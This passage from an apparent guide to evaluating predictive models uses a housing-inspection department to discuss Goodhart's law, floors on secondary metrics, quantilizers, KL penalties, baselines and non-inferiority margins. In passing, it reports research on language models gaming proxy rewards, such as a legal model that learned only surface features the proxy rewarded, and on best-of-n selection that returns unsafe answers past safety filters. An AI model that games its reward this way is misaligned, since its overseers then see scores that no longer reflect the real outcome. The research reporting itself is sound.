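| 4 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

Choosing the best of four clearly improves on picking at random, but choosing the best of fourteen is already worse. Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, in which the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, sometimes passing over the top-scoring answer gave about 10% more true reward than always taking it. Their method for tuning the selection rule requires the true reward for a sample of answers, so an organisation using it has to measure the real outcome at least once.

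How far optimisation can safely go also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, that means 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. (With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted just as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.)

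In *Better Call Reward* (2026), optimising a legal reasoning model for a proxy reward brought no benefit at any stage of training. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The model had learned to produce the surface features that the proxy rewarded, up to the limit on answer length.

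Most of these experiments compare one model's scores with another's, and they apply much stronger selection than a housing department would. Goodhart's law poses little risk to a director choosing among three finished rankings. The risk is greater if the analysts tune hundreds of versions against the same score, or if the score was a poor guide from the start.

### Work that nobody counts

Even a perfectly accurate metric can do harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains how this can happen when workers have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them.

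Suppose each housing inspector divides a 40-hour week between finding violations and going back to make sure that landlords repair them. Neither task helps tenants without the other, so let the benefit to tenants be the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives the maximum, 400. The department can count violations exactly but has no record of return visits. If inspectors earn a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide their time, they will split it evenly when asked. But if the department pays even a small bonus for each violation, inspectors earn the most by spending all 40 hours finding violations, which raises the count but reduces the benefit to tenants to zero.

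Holmström and Milgrom proved that in a case like this the employer should pay no bonus at all, even though it can measure one task perfectly. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete for the same person's time. They also considered dividing jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. Real inspectors care about tenants and would not abandon them for a few dollars, but promotion or a director's praise can also depend on the count.

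Recording return visits would solve this problem, but counting violations more accurately would not. The problem can also distort a comparison with current practice. If inspectors know that the director will judge the new ranking by violations found in one trial quarter, they may postpone return visits until the quarter is over, and any resulting increase in violations found will be credited to the ranking.

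### Maximising one metric with floors on the others

Alternatively, an organisation can maximise one metric and set a floor, the lowest acceptable value, on each of the others. It then chooses the option x with the highest m₁(x) among those for which m₂(x) ≥ f₂, m₃(x) ≥ f₃ and so on. For metrics where lower is better, such as staff hours, it sets a maximum instead.

Suppose the analysts produce three variants of the ranking with fire records, and the department worries about buildings where tenants never complain.

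| Variant | Violations found | Of which in buildings with no complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | 12 |
| B | 128 | 30 |
| C | 110 | 45 |

A director who chooses by the total alone picks A. Requiring at least 25 in the last column rules out A, and the choice becomes B. Unlike Simon's satisficer, the department compares all its options and still optimises, but only on one metric.

A common alternative is to add the columns, with a weight on the second. A weight below about 0.39 selects A, a weight above 1.2 selects C, and anything in between selects B. Few directors could say whether they meant 0.3 or 0.5, but they can argue sensibly about "at least 25". Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021), in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, say that one advantage of target levels is that a business can enter its own goals directly. In a weighted sum, a large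 gain in one column can also offset a collapse in the other, which a minimum level on each column prevents.

Setting a minimum level on one metric can lower the result on the main metric. In this example, raising the count in quiet buildings from 12 to 30 violations lowers the overall count by 7. The loss is sometimes close to zero. De Unánue and Sobrino cite studies of public-policy models in which making predictions fairer often reduced accuracy by a negligible amount, and they suggest that searching widely across versions of the whole system uncovers good compromises that would be missed by looking at a single model.

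Minimum levels help most with neglected work, provided the organisation can measure it. Requiring a minimum number of return visits, for example, would stop inspectors from dropping them, though perhaps not from rushing them. Minimum levels do not reduce the role of luck in testing, and they give only partial protection against Goodhart's law, because anything nobody thought to measure can still suffer.

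### Satisficing in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same approach to language models and credits it to Simon. Developers who want answers to be both helpful and harmless usually combine a score for each into one weighted score. The paper's method, SITAlign, instead maximises helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. It does this as the model generates text, without retraining it.

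A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates how the finished answer would score on every metric if each were chosen. It then calculates a multiplier, of the kind described above, for each threshold. The multiplier is zero if the answer would meet the threshold anyway and positive if it would otherwise fall short. SITAlign uses the multipliers to weight the scores, raises the probability of tokens with a high weighted score, and picks the next token. Calculating the multipliers exactly for every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them with a direct formula.

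To choose the threshold, the researchers had one model write answers to a set of prompts, scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12. With that threshold, SITAlign beat a leading weighted-sum method by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated each method's answers at least as good as a baseline model's. When the secondary goal was humour instead of harmlessness, the advantage was about 10%.

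The weighted-sum method scored higher on harmlessness. Each method did better on the metric it emphasised more, so the result doesn't show that setting minimum levels is better overall. It shows that a minimum level for harmlessness can allow a model to gain helpfulness by giving up harmlessness above that minimum. The minimum applies to an average over possible next tokens, so individual answers can still fall below it. A minimum at which almost one answer in ten may be harmful is good enough only for some purposes. The paper does not settle whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

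### Choosing at random from the better part of ordinary practice

Setting minimum levels requires a list of the things that could go wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a method that needs no such list. It starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents this as a formal version of satisficing.

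The method limits the expected cost of side effects, even those that nobody has thought of. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the baseline. The quantilizer picks a with probability γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and with probability zero if it is not. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

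expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × the baseline's expected cost,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times the baseline's. If ordinary practice causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. A maximiser has no such limit, because the highest-scoring action may be the disaster.

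In the example with outputs A, B and C, suppose that ordinary practice produces A 49% of the time, B 50% and C 1%, for an average acceptability of 0.745. A maximiser always picks C, so its average acceptability is 0.4. The top tenth by proxy score consists of all the Cs and enough As to fill the remaining 9%. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks A 90% of the time and C 10%, which is ten times as often as ordinary practice produces C, as the proof allows. Its average acceptability is 0.85.

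Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. To keep every possible cost within 1/q times the baseline's, a method can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does, since the cost could come entirely from that action. Within this limit, a method maximises its expected score by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, and so on, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-n sampling satisfies the same limit with n in place of 1/q, because an action can't be picked unless it turns up in one of the n draws. This may explain why choosing the best of a few ordinary options rarely goes badly wrong.

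The guarantee limits expected harm to ten times the baseline's, which may be tolerable if the baseline's is small but not if it is large. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions already tend to have very high or very low value, and in repeated games. If a harm depends on a sequence of decisions, the factor of ten can apply at each step, which allows a factor of 1,000 after three. Public bodies may also find it awkward to explain that they chose at random from a shortlist.

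### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. They maximise the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The solution multiplies each option's original probability by e<sup>score/λ</sup> and rescales the results to add up to one. With λ = 0.1 in the example, A gets a probability of 78%, B 20% and C 2%, and the average acceptability is 0.83. With λ close to zero, the method goes back to maximising the score and picks C.

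Gao and colleagues found that a penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given distance from the original model. This suggests that a penalty may do no better than stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues treat the distance as a budget and conclude that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

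A KL penalty gives weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. It penalises the average change in probabilities, and a large proportional increase in the probability of a very unlikely action hardly affects that average. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of about 0.08, compared with about 1.4 for taking the best of ten samples. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise that probability to at most one in 100,000.

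The housing department could use a simple version of the same idea by using the model to choose 100 of the 300 buildings in the first quarter and having the inspector choose the other 200.

### The case against floors

People can meet a minimum level without doing what it was meant to ensure. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach reported in 2010 that when officials began judging Chicago schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for those furthest behind. Teachers had good reason to concentrate on pupils who were close to passing. Similarly, the housing department could meet a minimum number of visits by making five-minute return visits.

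A minimum level can fail even when nobody is trying to get round it, because the measurement behind it is a proxy. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that write many answers, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return whichever of the rest has the highest reward score. Even a filter that is nearly always right isn't enough if the unsafe answers it passes tend to score highest. For example, if 1% of all answers wrongly pass the filter and also outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe one 63% of the time when it chooses from 100 answers, and 99% of the time when it chooses from 500.

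In their experiment with a real filter and prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, 9.1% of single answers that passed the filter were unsafe according to a separate classifier. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 256 answers raised this to 13.4% with one reward model but lowered it to 6.8% with another. The filter and the answers were the same both times, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed. An organisation therefore has to judge a minimum level by checking the options that the whole procedure selects, not by testing that level alone.

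Floors also give no credit for improvements above them. Suppose the floor is 25 violations in quiet buildings, and two variants each find 128 violations overall, one with 30 in quiet buildings and the other with 60. They would rank equally, and both would rank below a third that found 129 with exactly 25 in quiet buildings. A variant that found 160 with 24 in quiet buildings would be rejected, although a difference of one building is well within chance. The department can reduce both problems by comparing the variants whose scores on the main metric are close and by looking again at any that narrowly miss a floor.

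The minimum level is often arbitrary. SITAlign, for example, sets its minimum harmlessness score at −12, which is simply the edge of one of six equal bands into which the researchers had divided the scores. Raising the minimum reduced helpfulness and, beyond some point, hardly improved harmlessness. A chart showing such results at several possible minimums is a better basis for choosing one than a round number. De Unánue and Sobrino would leave the choice to the people responsible for the policy, with analysts setting out the trade-offs of each option.

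A more basic objection is that floors are unnecessary when the organisation can measure its goal well. If one metric captured everything the department wanted, a floor on anything else would either change nothing or force it to accept a worse result. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies trained on more data allowed higher gold scores. Wachi and colleagues also tested a cautious method that limits how heavily selection can favour a few high-scoring answers. With the better-behaved reward model, this method returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain maximisation above the floor. Spending money on a better measure of the goal, where that is possible, is often more useful than spending it on a more elaborate set of constraints.

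The housing department wants safe homes, but it can't measure safety directly before 1 March. A reasonable metric to maximise is violations found per 300 inspections, with minimum levels for violations found in buildings that produce no complaints and for return visits, and a maximum of 10 staff hours a week. The director should write these limits down before seeing any variant's results, because afterwards it is easy to justify a minimum that the favourite already meets. Somebody should also revisit a few repaired buildings at random and not use the findings to choose a variant, so that the department has at least one measure that nobody has optimised. The inspector's list's current results are an obvious starting point for each minimum, but so far the department has measured only the list's total of 90.

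## Writing down the baseline and the required margin

Nobody in the housing department has recorded how many dangerous buildings the inspector's list misses, how long tenants wait for a visit or how many staff hours the list takes. A model could find more violations and still do worse on all of these. Before testing starts, the director needs to get a fuller record of current practice and decide how large a difference from it would matter.

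### Recording what happens now

The record should describe what people do, which may differ from the manual. For example, the manual may rank buildings by number of complaints, but the senior inspector skips landlords who made repairs promptly last time and adds a few streets from memory. An analyst can learn this by watching the inspector draw up a list and asking who does it when the inspector is on holiday.

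The analyst should also note which cases the method covers. If the inspector considers only the 6,000 buildings with a complaint on file and the model ranks all 20,000 in the city, some of the model's advantage may come from having more buildings to choose from.

Errors are harder to record because the files include the 210 visits a quarter that found nothing serious, but not the dangerous buildings that nobody visited. To estimate how many of those there are, the department has to inspect some unlisted buildings at random. If 100 such visits found 4 buildings with serious violations, the best estimate would be about 790 among the 19,700 buildings off the list, though anything from about 200 to 2,000 would fit the sample. The visits would take up a third of a quarter's inspections and give only a rough estimate, but without it nobody can tell whether either method finds most of the dangerous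 buildings or very few of them.

For delay, the median and the slowest tenth of cases are more useful than the average, which can be low even when some tenants wait a year. The cost should include the hours spent on visits that find no violations as well as those spent on the list. The analyst should break down every figure by district, building size and tenants' language, since a method that finds violations in 30% of visits overall may find them in 40% in one district and 10% in another.

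A single quarter's records aren't enough to set the baseline, because with a standard error of about 8, counts of 80 and 100 would both be ordinary results for the same inspector. Averaging eight quarters cuts the standard error to about 3, and comparing them shows whether winter, when heating fails, differs from summer.

### What to compare the model with

De Unánue and Sobrino use "baseline" to mean current practice, but engineers often use it to mean something else. In Microsoft's *ML model production checklist*, the baseline is the simplest model anyone can come up with, such as a threshold, a random guess or always giving the most common answer. If 70% of the pictures in a collection show cats, a program that always answers "cat" is 70% accurate. It is worth comparing a new model with both kinds of baseline, and there are several other possible comparisons.

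| Comparator | In the housing department | What the model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | No planned inspections | Inspecting with the model is better than not inspecting |
| One-line rule | Visit the 300 buildings with the most complaints | The model's extra complexity is useful |
| Staff alone | The inspector working from memory | The model knows more than the inspector does unaided |
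| Staff with existing tools | The inspector with the complaints database | Adopting the model would improve on current practice |
| Old model | A risk score from some years ago | The new version is better than the last one |
| Cheapest improvement | The inspector with fire department records | The model adds something that a small change would not |

Outcomes usually change even without intervention. If landlords repair a fifth of serious violations within the quarter without any visit, the department shouldn't credit those repairs to either list. An old model is a convenient comparator because it can be rerun on the same cases, but small improvements over each previous version can hide a long decline relative to all the other alternatives.

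The comparison with staff and their existing tools matters most for the decision, because the model would replace them. The comparison with the cheapest improvement to current practice is the next most important, and organisations usually leave it out.

### Why beating a neglected baseline proves little

Suppose the inspector would find 115 violations if given the fire department's records. The analysts' original model, which finds 105, beats the current list only because the inspector doesn't have those records. The inspector's department could get them for free in a spreadsheet. Adopting the model would help the department, but sending the inspector the spreadsheet would help more, and sooner.

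Medical researchers have made this mistake in published papers. *Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) re-examined several published health models. In one case study, on deaths from Covid-19, a carefully built simple model beat both the simple model in the original paper and the deep-learning model it proposed. Other papers had no baseline, so readers couldn't tell whether the added complexity improved the predictions.

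A weak comparator can also make a model appear to have learned something it hasn't. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (2017) demonstrated this on two real datasets used to predict people's states of mind from other data about them. For example, if half the participants usually rate their mood at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 7, predicting the overall average of 5 is wrong by about 2 every time. A model that has learned only to identify each participant will do far better, even though it can't distinguish a person's good days from their bad ones. Predicting each person's usual mood would do just as well. In housing, the equivalent rule is to revisit the buildings that failed last time.

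Opponents of a model could always demand one more improvement to the baseline. A reasonable limit is to include only changes that the organisation could and would make before the decision date, for a small fraction of the model's cost. Using the fire records meets this test, but hiring three more senior inspectors does not.

### Human baselines in AI evaluation

Researchers who compare AI systems with people also have to choose whom to test and what help to allow. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or AI system starts with a short summary, asks questions, orders tests at a price and commits to a diagnosis. Twenty-one doctors from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, were right 19.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2,963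 per case. The Microsoft researchers' own system was right about 80% of the time, at about $2,400 per case.

The study barred the doctors from using search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the published cases are on the internet. That is sensible for measuring what a doctor knows, but as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, practising doctors look things up and ask colleagues, and the generalists in the study would refer many such patients to a specialist. The fourfold gap is therefore between the system and doctors working without their usual help. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would need to compare it with a generalist who can use a search engine, ask a colleague or refer the patient. It would also need to include ordinary patients in the test, because none of the 304 patients in the study was healthy, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

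*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant. Two people attempted each task. The AI agent scored below the better of the two on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. The tasks are too different from those in the diagnosis study to compare the results. But an organisation whose staff already work with AI needs a baseline of staff using AI, because they may no longer do any of the work without it.

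*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, let its human experts use an AI to write code but not to design the experiments or interpret the results, which isolates the skill under study. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, which is a demanding standard. Picking the higher of two scores also inflates the baseline, as picking the best-scoring model inflates that model's score. If the experts are equally good, the inflation averages 0.56 standard deviations. Best attempts are a fair comparator for the few organisations that have several people try each case and can tell who did best.

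Which people to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about general human-level ability. A housing department checking whether a model beats its current practice should test its own inspectors.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, has the most practical list of what to write down about a human baseline. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, which tools they could use, what motivated them, the uncertainty in their average score, and any differences between their test and the model's. The standard warns that people who lack time, tools or incentives will score artificially low. This would exaggerate the model's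 danger in a safety test and its usefulness in a purchasing decision.

### Differences between individual staff

The most accurate doctor in the diagnosis study was right 41% of the time, twice the average. Some of that is luck, since each doctor completed about 36 cases. If all 21 doctors had a true accuracy of 20%, we would still expect the best one to score about a third. But 41% is high enough to suggest real differences in skill.

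Differences between inspectors can change the decision. Suppose a larger department has five inspectors who each choose their own buildings. Three find serious violations in 35% of visits and two in 22.5%, for an average of 30%. A model that finds them in 33% beats the average, so the department might give it to everyone and get 33%. If it gave the model only to the two weaker inspectors, it would get 34.2%. It might do even better by having those two spend a month with the other three, another cheap way to improve the baseline.

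An average can also combine the results of people who do their job properly with those of people who don't. If one inspector was ill for half of the baseline year, the director has to decide whether to compare the new model with how the department actually performed that year or with how it should have performed.

### A legal example: the careful and competent driver

British lawmakers faced this choice with self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

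The principles are not yet in force. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation ran until 9 September and the final statement should go to Parliament for approval in 2027, depending on the outcome.

In 2022 the Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, set out three standards for self-driving vehicles: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The people they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. The draft adopts the competent and careful driver. The department explains that this standard is stricter than the average driver because average drivers include people who are drunk,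 distracted, or competent but careless.

An invented example shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose careful drivers account for 90% of miles and have one serious crash per million miles, while the other 10% of miles produce eleven per million. The average is two. A vehicle with 1.5 crashes per million miles is 25% safer than the average driver but 50% more dangerous than the careful one. If it replaced only careful drivers, it would make the roads more dangerous. A vehicle that matched the careful driver would not add crashes, and would prevent some when it replaced drunk drivers.

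A large enough improvement on the average can make the distinction unimportant. The consultation cites research by the American operator Waymo, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. In the invented example, an 85% cut from the average would leave 0.3 crashes per million miles, well below the careful driver's one. The department cautions that the findings come from a single operator and may not apply to others or to British roads.

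The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because early British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, crash rates vary by type of road, and crash figures arrive only after the vehicle is on the road. The draft instead has ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Examiners can test these before authorisation, but it is an assumption that good behaviour will produce fewer crashes, and the government must check it in yearly reports. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

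Some respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody has defined a higher one, and the department worried that demanding one would delay vehicles that could already save lives. When the assessment uses evidence about human drivers, the draft requires it to come from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. RoSPA, an accident-prevention charity, had warned that aggregate comparisons can hide such differences.

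For the housing department, the counterpart would be an inspector who follows the department's procedure with a normal workload. The department should still record how its inspectors actually perform, because its gain from switching would depend on their performance.

### Three kinds of margin

Once the comparator is fixed, the director has to state what result would count as passing. The usual method starts with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, explains the two standard tests. A new treatment is superior if the whole interval for its advantage lies above zero. It is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −Δ, where the margin Δ is the largest acceptable loss. An organisation can also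 require a minimum gain by requiring the whole interval to lie above it.

If the housing department treats its counts of 105 and 90 as coming from separate samples of 300 buildings each, the interval for the difference runs from about 7 fewer violations to 37 more.

| What the department wants to show | The interval must lie above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 10 more | +10 | Not shown |
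| The model finds more | 0 | Not shown |
| The model finds no more than 10 fewer | −10 | Shown |

Plain superiority is the right requirement when the two methods take about the same resources to run and switching takes almost none, but switching usually takes enough time to matter. If staff could have found 40 violations in the time needed for training and data cleaning, and the department expects to keep the model for four quarters, the model has to find 10 more violations a quarter than current practice to break even. If the department keeps it for eight quarters, the model has to find 5 more a quarter.

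Non-inferiority suits a candidate whose main attraction is that it is cheaper or faster. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by one or two radiologists with AI support. The AI reduced the radiologists' workload, so the main question was whether more cancers would appear between screenings. The researchers set a margin of 20%, which meant the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to stay below 1.20. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just within the margin, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

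The trial therefore doesn't show that AI reduces these cancers, and the data are also consistent with an 18% increase. The interval is wide despite the trial's size because it is based on only about 175 cancers. In absolute terms, the margin allowed about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women, which is easier to judge than "20%".

Careless testing makes non-inferiority easier to show. Suppose a model's decisions are 6 points less accurate than the staff's, but staff ignore it half the time and decide as before. The measured gap will be about 3 points, and the model may pass a test with a 5-point margin. In a superiority test, the same carelessness would shrink a better model's measured advantage, which favours current practice. Anyone who proposes a non-inferiority test should therefore show that it could detect a worse model.

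### Who sets the margin, and when

The director of the housing department should decide how many missed violations are tolerable, after hearing from inspectors and tenants, because statistics can't determine this. The European Medicines Agency similarly says the acceptable loss should rest on knowledge of the disease and of patients' experience, and it recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. The analysts can work out how large a test each margin requires, but people who built or sold the model shouldn't choose the margin it has to meet.

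The agency also rules out two common reasons for widening the margin. If a test of practical size can't exclude a serious loss, the organisation should admit this and keep the margin as it is. It also shouldn't widen the margin for benefits it merely assumes, such as convenience. An office that wants to trade a little accuracy for a lot of speed can still do so openly by requiring the candidate to demonstrate the time saving in the same test.

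In a conference talk critical of non-inferiority trials, Phillips called the margin essentially arbitrary and said that in practice it is the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. That is a fair description of many margins, and a reason to write down how the margin was chosen, so that a tenant or an auditor can dispute it.

The director should fix the margin, like the floors, before seeing any results. In the trial quarter, the lower end of the interval was 7 fewer violations. Someone who knows this can pass the model by proposing a margin of 10 or fail it by proposing 5, and either number would sound reasonable. The director should also choose the test in advance, because a department that set out to prove the model better and failed shouldn't then announce that the model is non-inferior.

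The choice of test can affect the conclusion even when everyone is honest. *Superiority and non-inferiority* (Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst, 2018) compares two trials of the same change in HIV treatment.

| | SECOND-LINE | EARNEST |
|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Non-inferiority, margin of 12 points | Superiority |
| Treatment succeeded, old and new | 81% and 83% | 60% and 64% |
| Difference and interval, in points | 1.8 (−4.7 to 8.3) | 4.2 (−2.4 to 10.7) |
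| Investigators' conclusion | The new drug is an acceptable alternative | There is no advantage in switching |

The results are similar, but the advice is opposite. Dunn and colleagues conclude that researchers should drop the sharp division between the two tests and concentrate on the interval. In SECOND-LINE, they would stress that the new drug was at most 4.7 points worse and pay little attention to the 12-point margin. They accept a margin fixed in advance when an agency must make a yes-or-no decision about a drug, and the housing director is in a similar position. The director can follow both pieces of advice by fixing the margin for the decision and publishing the whole interval for other readers.

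Dunn and colleagues also quote the health economist Karl Claxton, who argued that which option counts as current practice is an irrelevant historical accident. This is right once the organisation has counted the costs of switching. The inspector's list deserves credit for already being in place only to the extent that replacing it costs something.

### How many cases the test needs

For a non-inferiority test on a success rate, with separate groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each group is

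n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where p is the success rate expected in both groups and Δ is the margin, written as a proportion. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2p(1 − p)/n). To pass, the observed difference must lie at least 1.96 standard errors above −Δ, which limits the chance of approving a candidate that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. If the two methods are truly equal, the observed difference will land above a point 0.84 standard errors below zero 80% of the time. The margin therefore has to span 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

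| Margin, with p = 0.9 | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 565 |
| 3 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 3,530 |
| 1 point | 14,100 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. Accepting a larger risk of wrongly passing the candidate reduces that number by less than people expect. With a 5% risk instead of 2.5%, the formula gives 445 cases for a margin of 5 points. *artbin*, a program for planning trials, uses a more exact method and gives 457.

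If the candidate is expected to be better than the baseline, a more general formula applies, of the kind found in *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China*:

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)](1.96 + 0.84)² / (D − M)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, D is the true difference between them, and M is the value that the interval must lie above. If the housing model really finds 105 violations per 300 buildings and the inspector 90, showing that the model finds no more than 10 fewer takes about 490 inspections per method. Showing that it finds more takes about 1,370. Showing that it finds at least 10 more takes about 12,300, because the true gain exceeds the requirement by only 5.

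The department makes 1,200 inspections a year. At that rate, it could show non-inferiority within a year, but it would need more than two years to show superiority and about twenty to show the minimum gain. It can't establish the minimum gain with live inspections alone, so the director should know before 1 March that the decision will rest partly on old records and on judgement.

### A specification for a claims office

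A hypothetical travel insurer pays a fixed £150 when an airline delays a customer's bag by more than 12 hours. Its claims office wants a model to approve straightforward claims, which would cost £20,000 a month. The office handles 4,000 claims a month and staff time costs £30 an hour, so each minute saved per claim is worth £2,000 a month. The model would therefore have to save an average of 10 minutes per claim to cover its cost.

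The office is willing to lose up to 3 points of accuracy. That could mean 120 more wrong payments a month, costing £18,000, which is equivalent to 9 minutes of staff time per claim. It therefore requires a saving of at least 19 minutes per claim, enough to cover the cost of both the system and the largest loss of accuracy the test allows. Testing a margin of 1 point would have required seven months of claims, but the office chose 3 points because it can afford the £18,000. If it couldn't, it would need a smaller margin, even if the test took longer.

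| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to use the model from 1 April 2027; the head of claims decides by 15 March |
| Candidate | The model recommends payment or passes the claim on; an assessor confirms each payment, and only an assessor can refuse a claim |
| Baseline | 24 assessors with the airline database and a checklist introduced in August 2026 as a cheap improvement |
| Cases | All delayed-bag claims except suspected fraud |
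| Baseline errors | Of 1,200 claims from September to November 2026, 90% correct, 6% wrongly paid, 4% wrongly refused |
| Baseline delay and cost | Median 9 working days, slowest tenth over 24 days; 50 minutes of staff time per claim |
| Spread | Individual assessors from 74% to 98% correct; telephone claims 85%, online claims 92% |
| Also compare with | Paying every claim that has an airline delay report attached and sending the rest to assessors |
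| Accuracy requirement | Non-inferiority: the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly above −3 points |
| Time requirement | Minimum gain: the 95% interval for the saving lies wholly above 19 minutes per claim |
| Floors | At least 82% of telephone claims correct; slowest tenth no slower than now. These are warning levels, since a proper 3-point test on telephone claims alone would need about 2,220 per group |
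| Test size | 1,570 claims per group, chosen at random; reviewers don't know which group a claim came from |
| Set by | The head of claims, the finance manager and a customer representative, who sign on 11 January 2027, before the test starts |
| If the candidate fails | The assessors and checklist stay; a different margin requires a new test on new claims |

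## Comparing the model with current practice on past cases

The housing department would need more than two years of live inspections to show that its model beats the inspector's list, and the budget closes on 1 March. But the department already has several years of inspection records, and a wrong choice on an old case harms nobody. The analysts can start by comparing the buildings the model would have picked in past quarters with the ones the inspector picked.

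### The procedure in order

1. Split the records by date. The model learns from everything before a cut-off and ranks buildings for the quarter after it. The analysts then move the cut-off forward and repeat.
2. Restore the records to what they contained on each cut-off date.
3. Run the model, the inspector's list and any simpler rule on the same buildings for the same quarter.
4. Score each method on the number of cases the organisation can act on, which here is 300.
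5. Leave the most recent period alone until only one version of the model remains, then score that version on it once.

| The model learns from records up to | It ranks buildings for | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | October to December 2024 | Choosing between versions |
| December 2024 | January to March 2025 | Choosing between versions |
| March 2025 | April to June 2025 | Choosing between versions |
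| June 2025 | July to September 2025 | Choosing between versions |
| September 2025, then updated each quarter | October 2025 to September 2026 | Final score |

Many analysts shuffle the records instead and test on a random fifth of them. Suppose a building's boiler failed in June and inspectors recorded it again in August. After shuffling, the model may learn from the August record and then "predict" the June one. De Unánue and Sobrino object that shuffling ignores the order of events, even though the system will have to predict later events from earlier ones. They allow shuffling for fixed benchmarks and for scientific data that doesn't change, but not for decisions in institutions.

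Splitting by date isn't enough if clerks have edited the records since. For example, if clerks mark a landlord as under enforcement after an inspector finds a serious violation, that column reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. The analysts need dated entries or old backups to recover the records as they were before each inspection, and they should be suspicious of any single column that makes the model much better.

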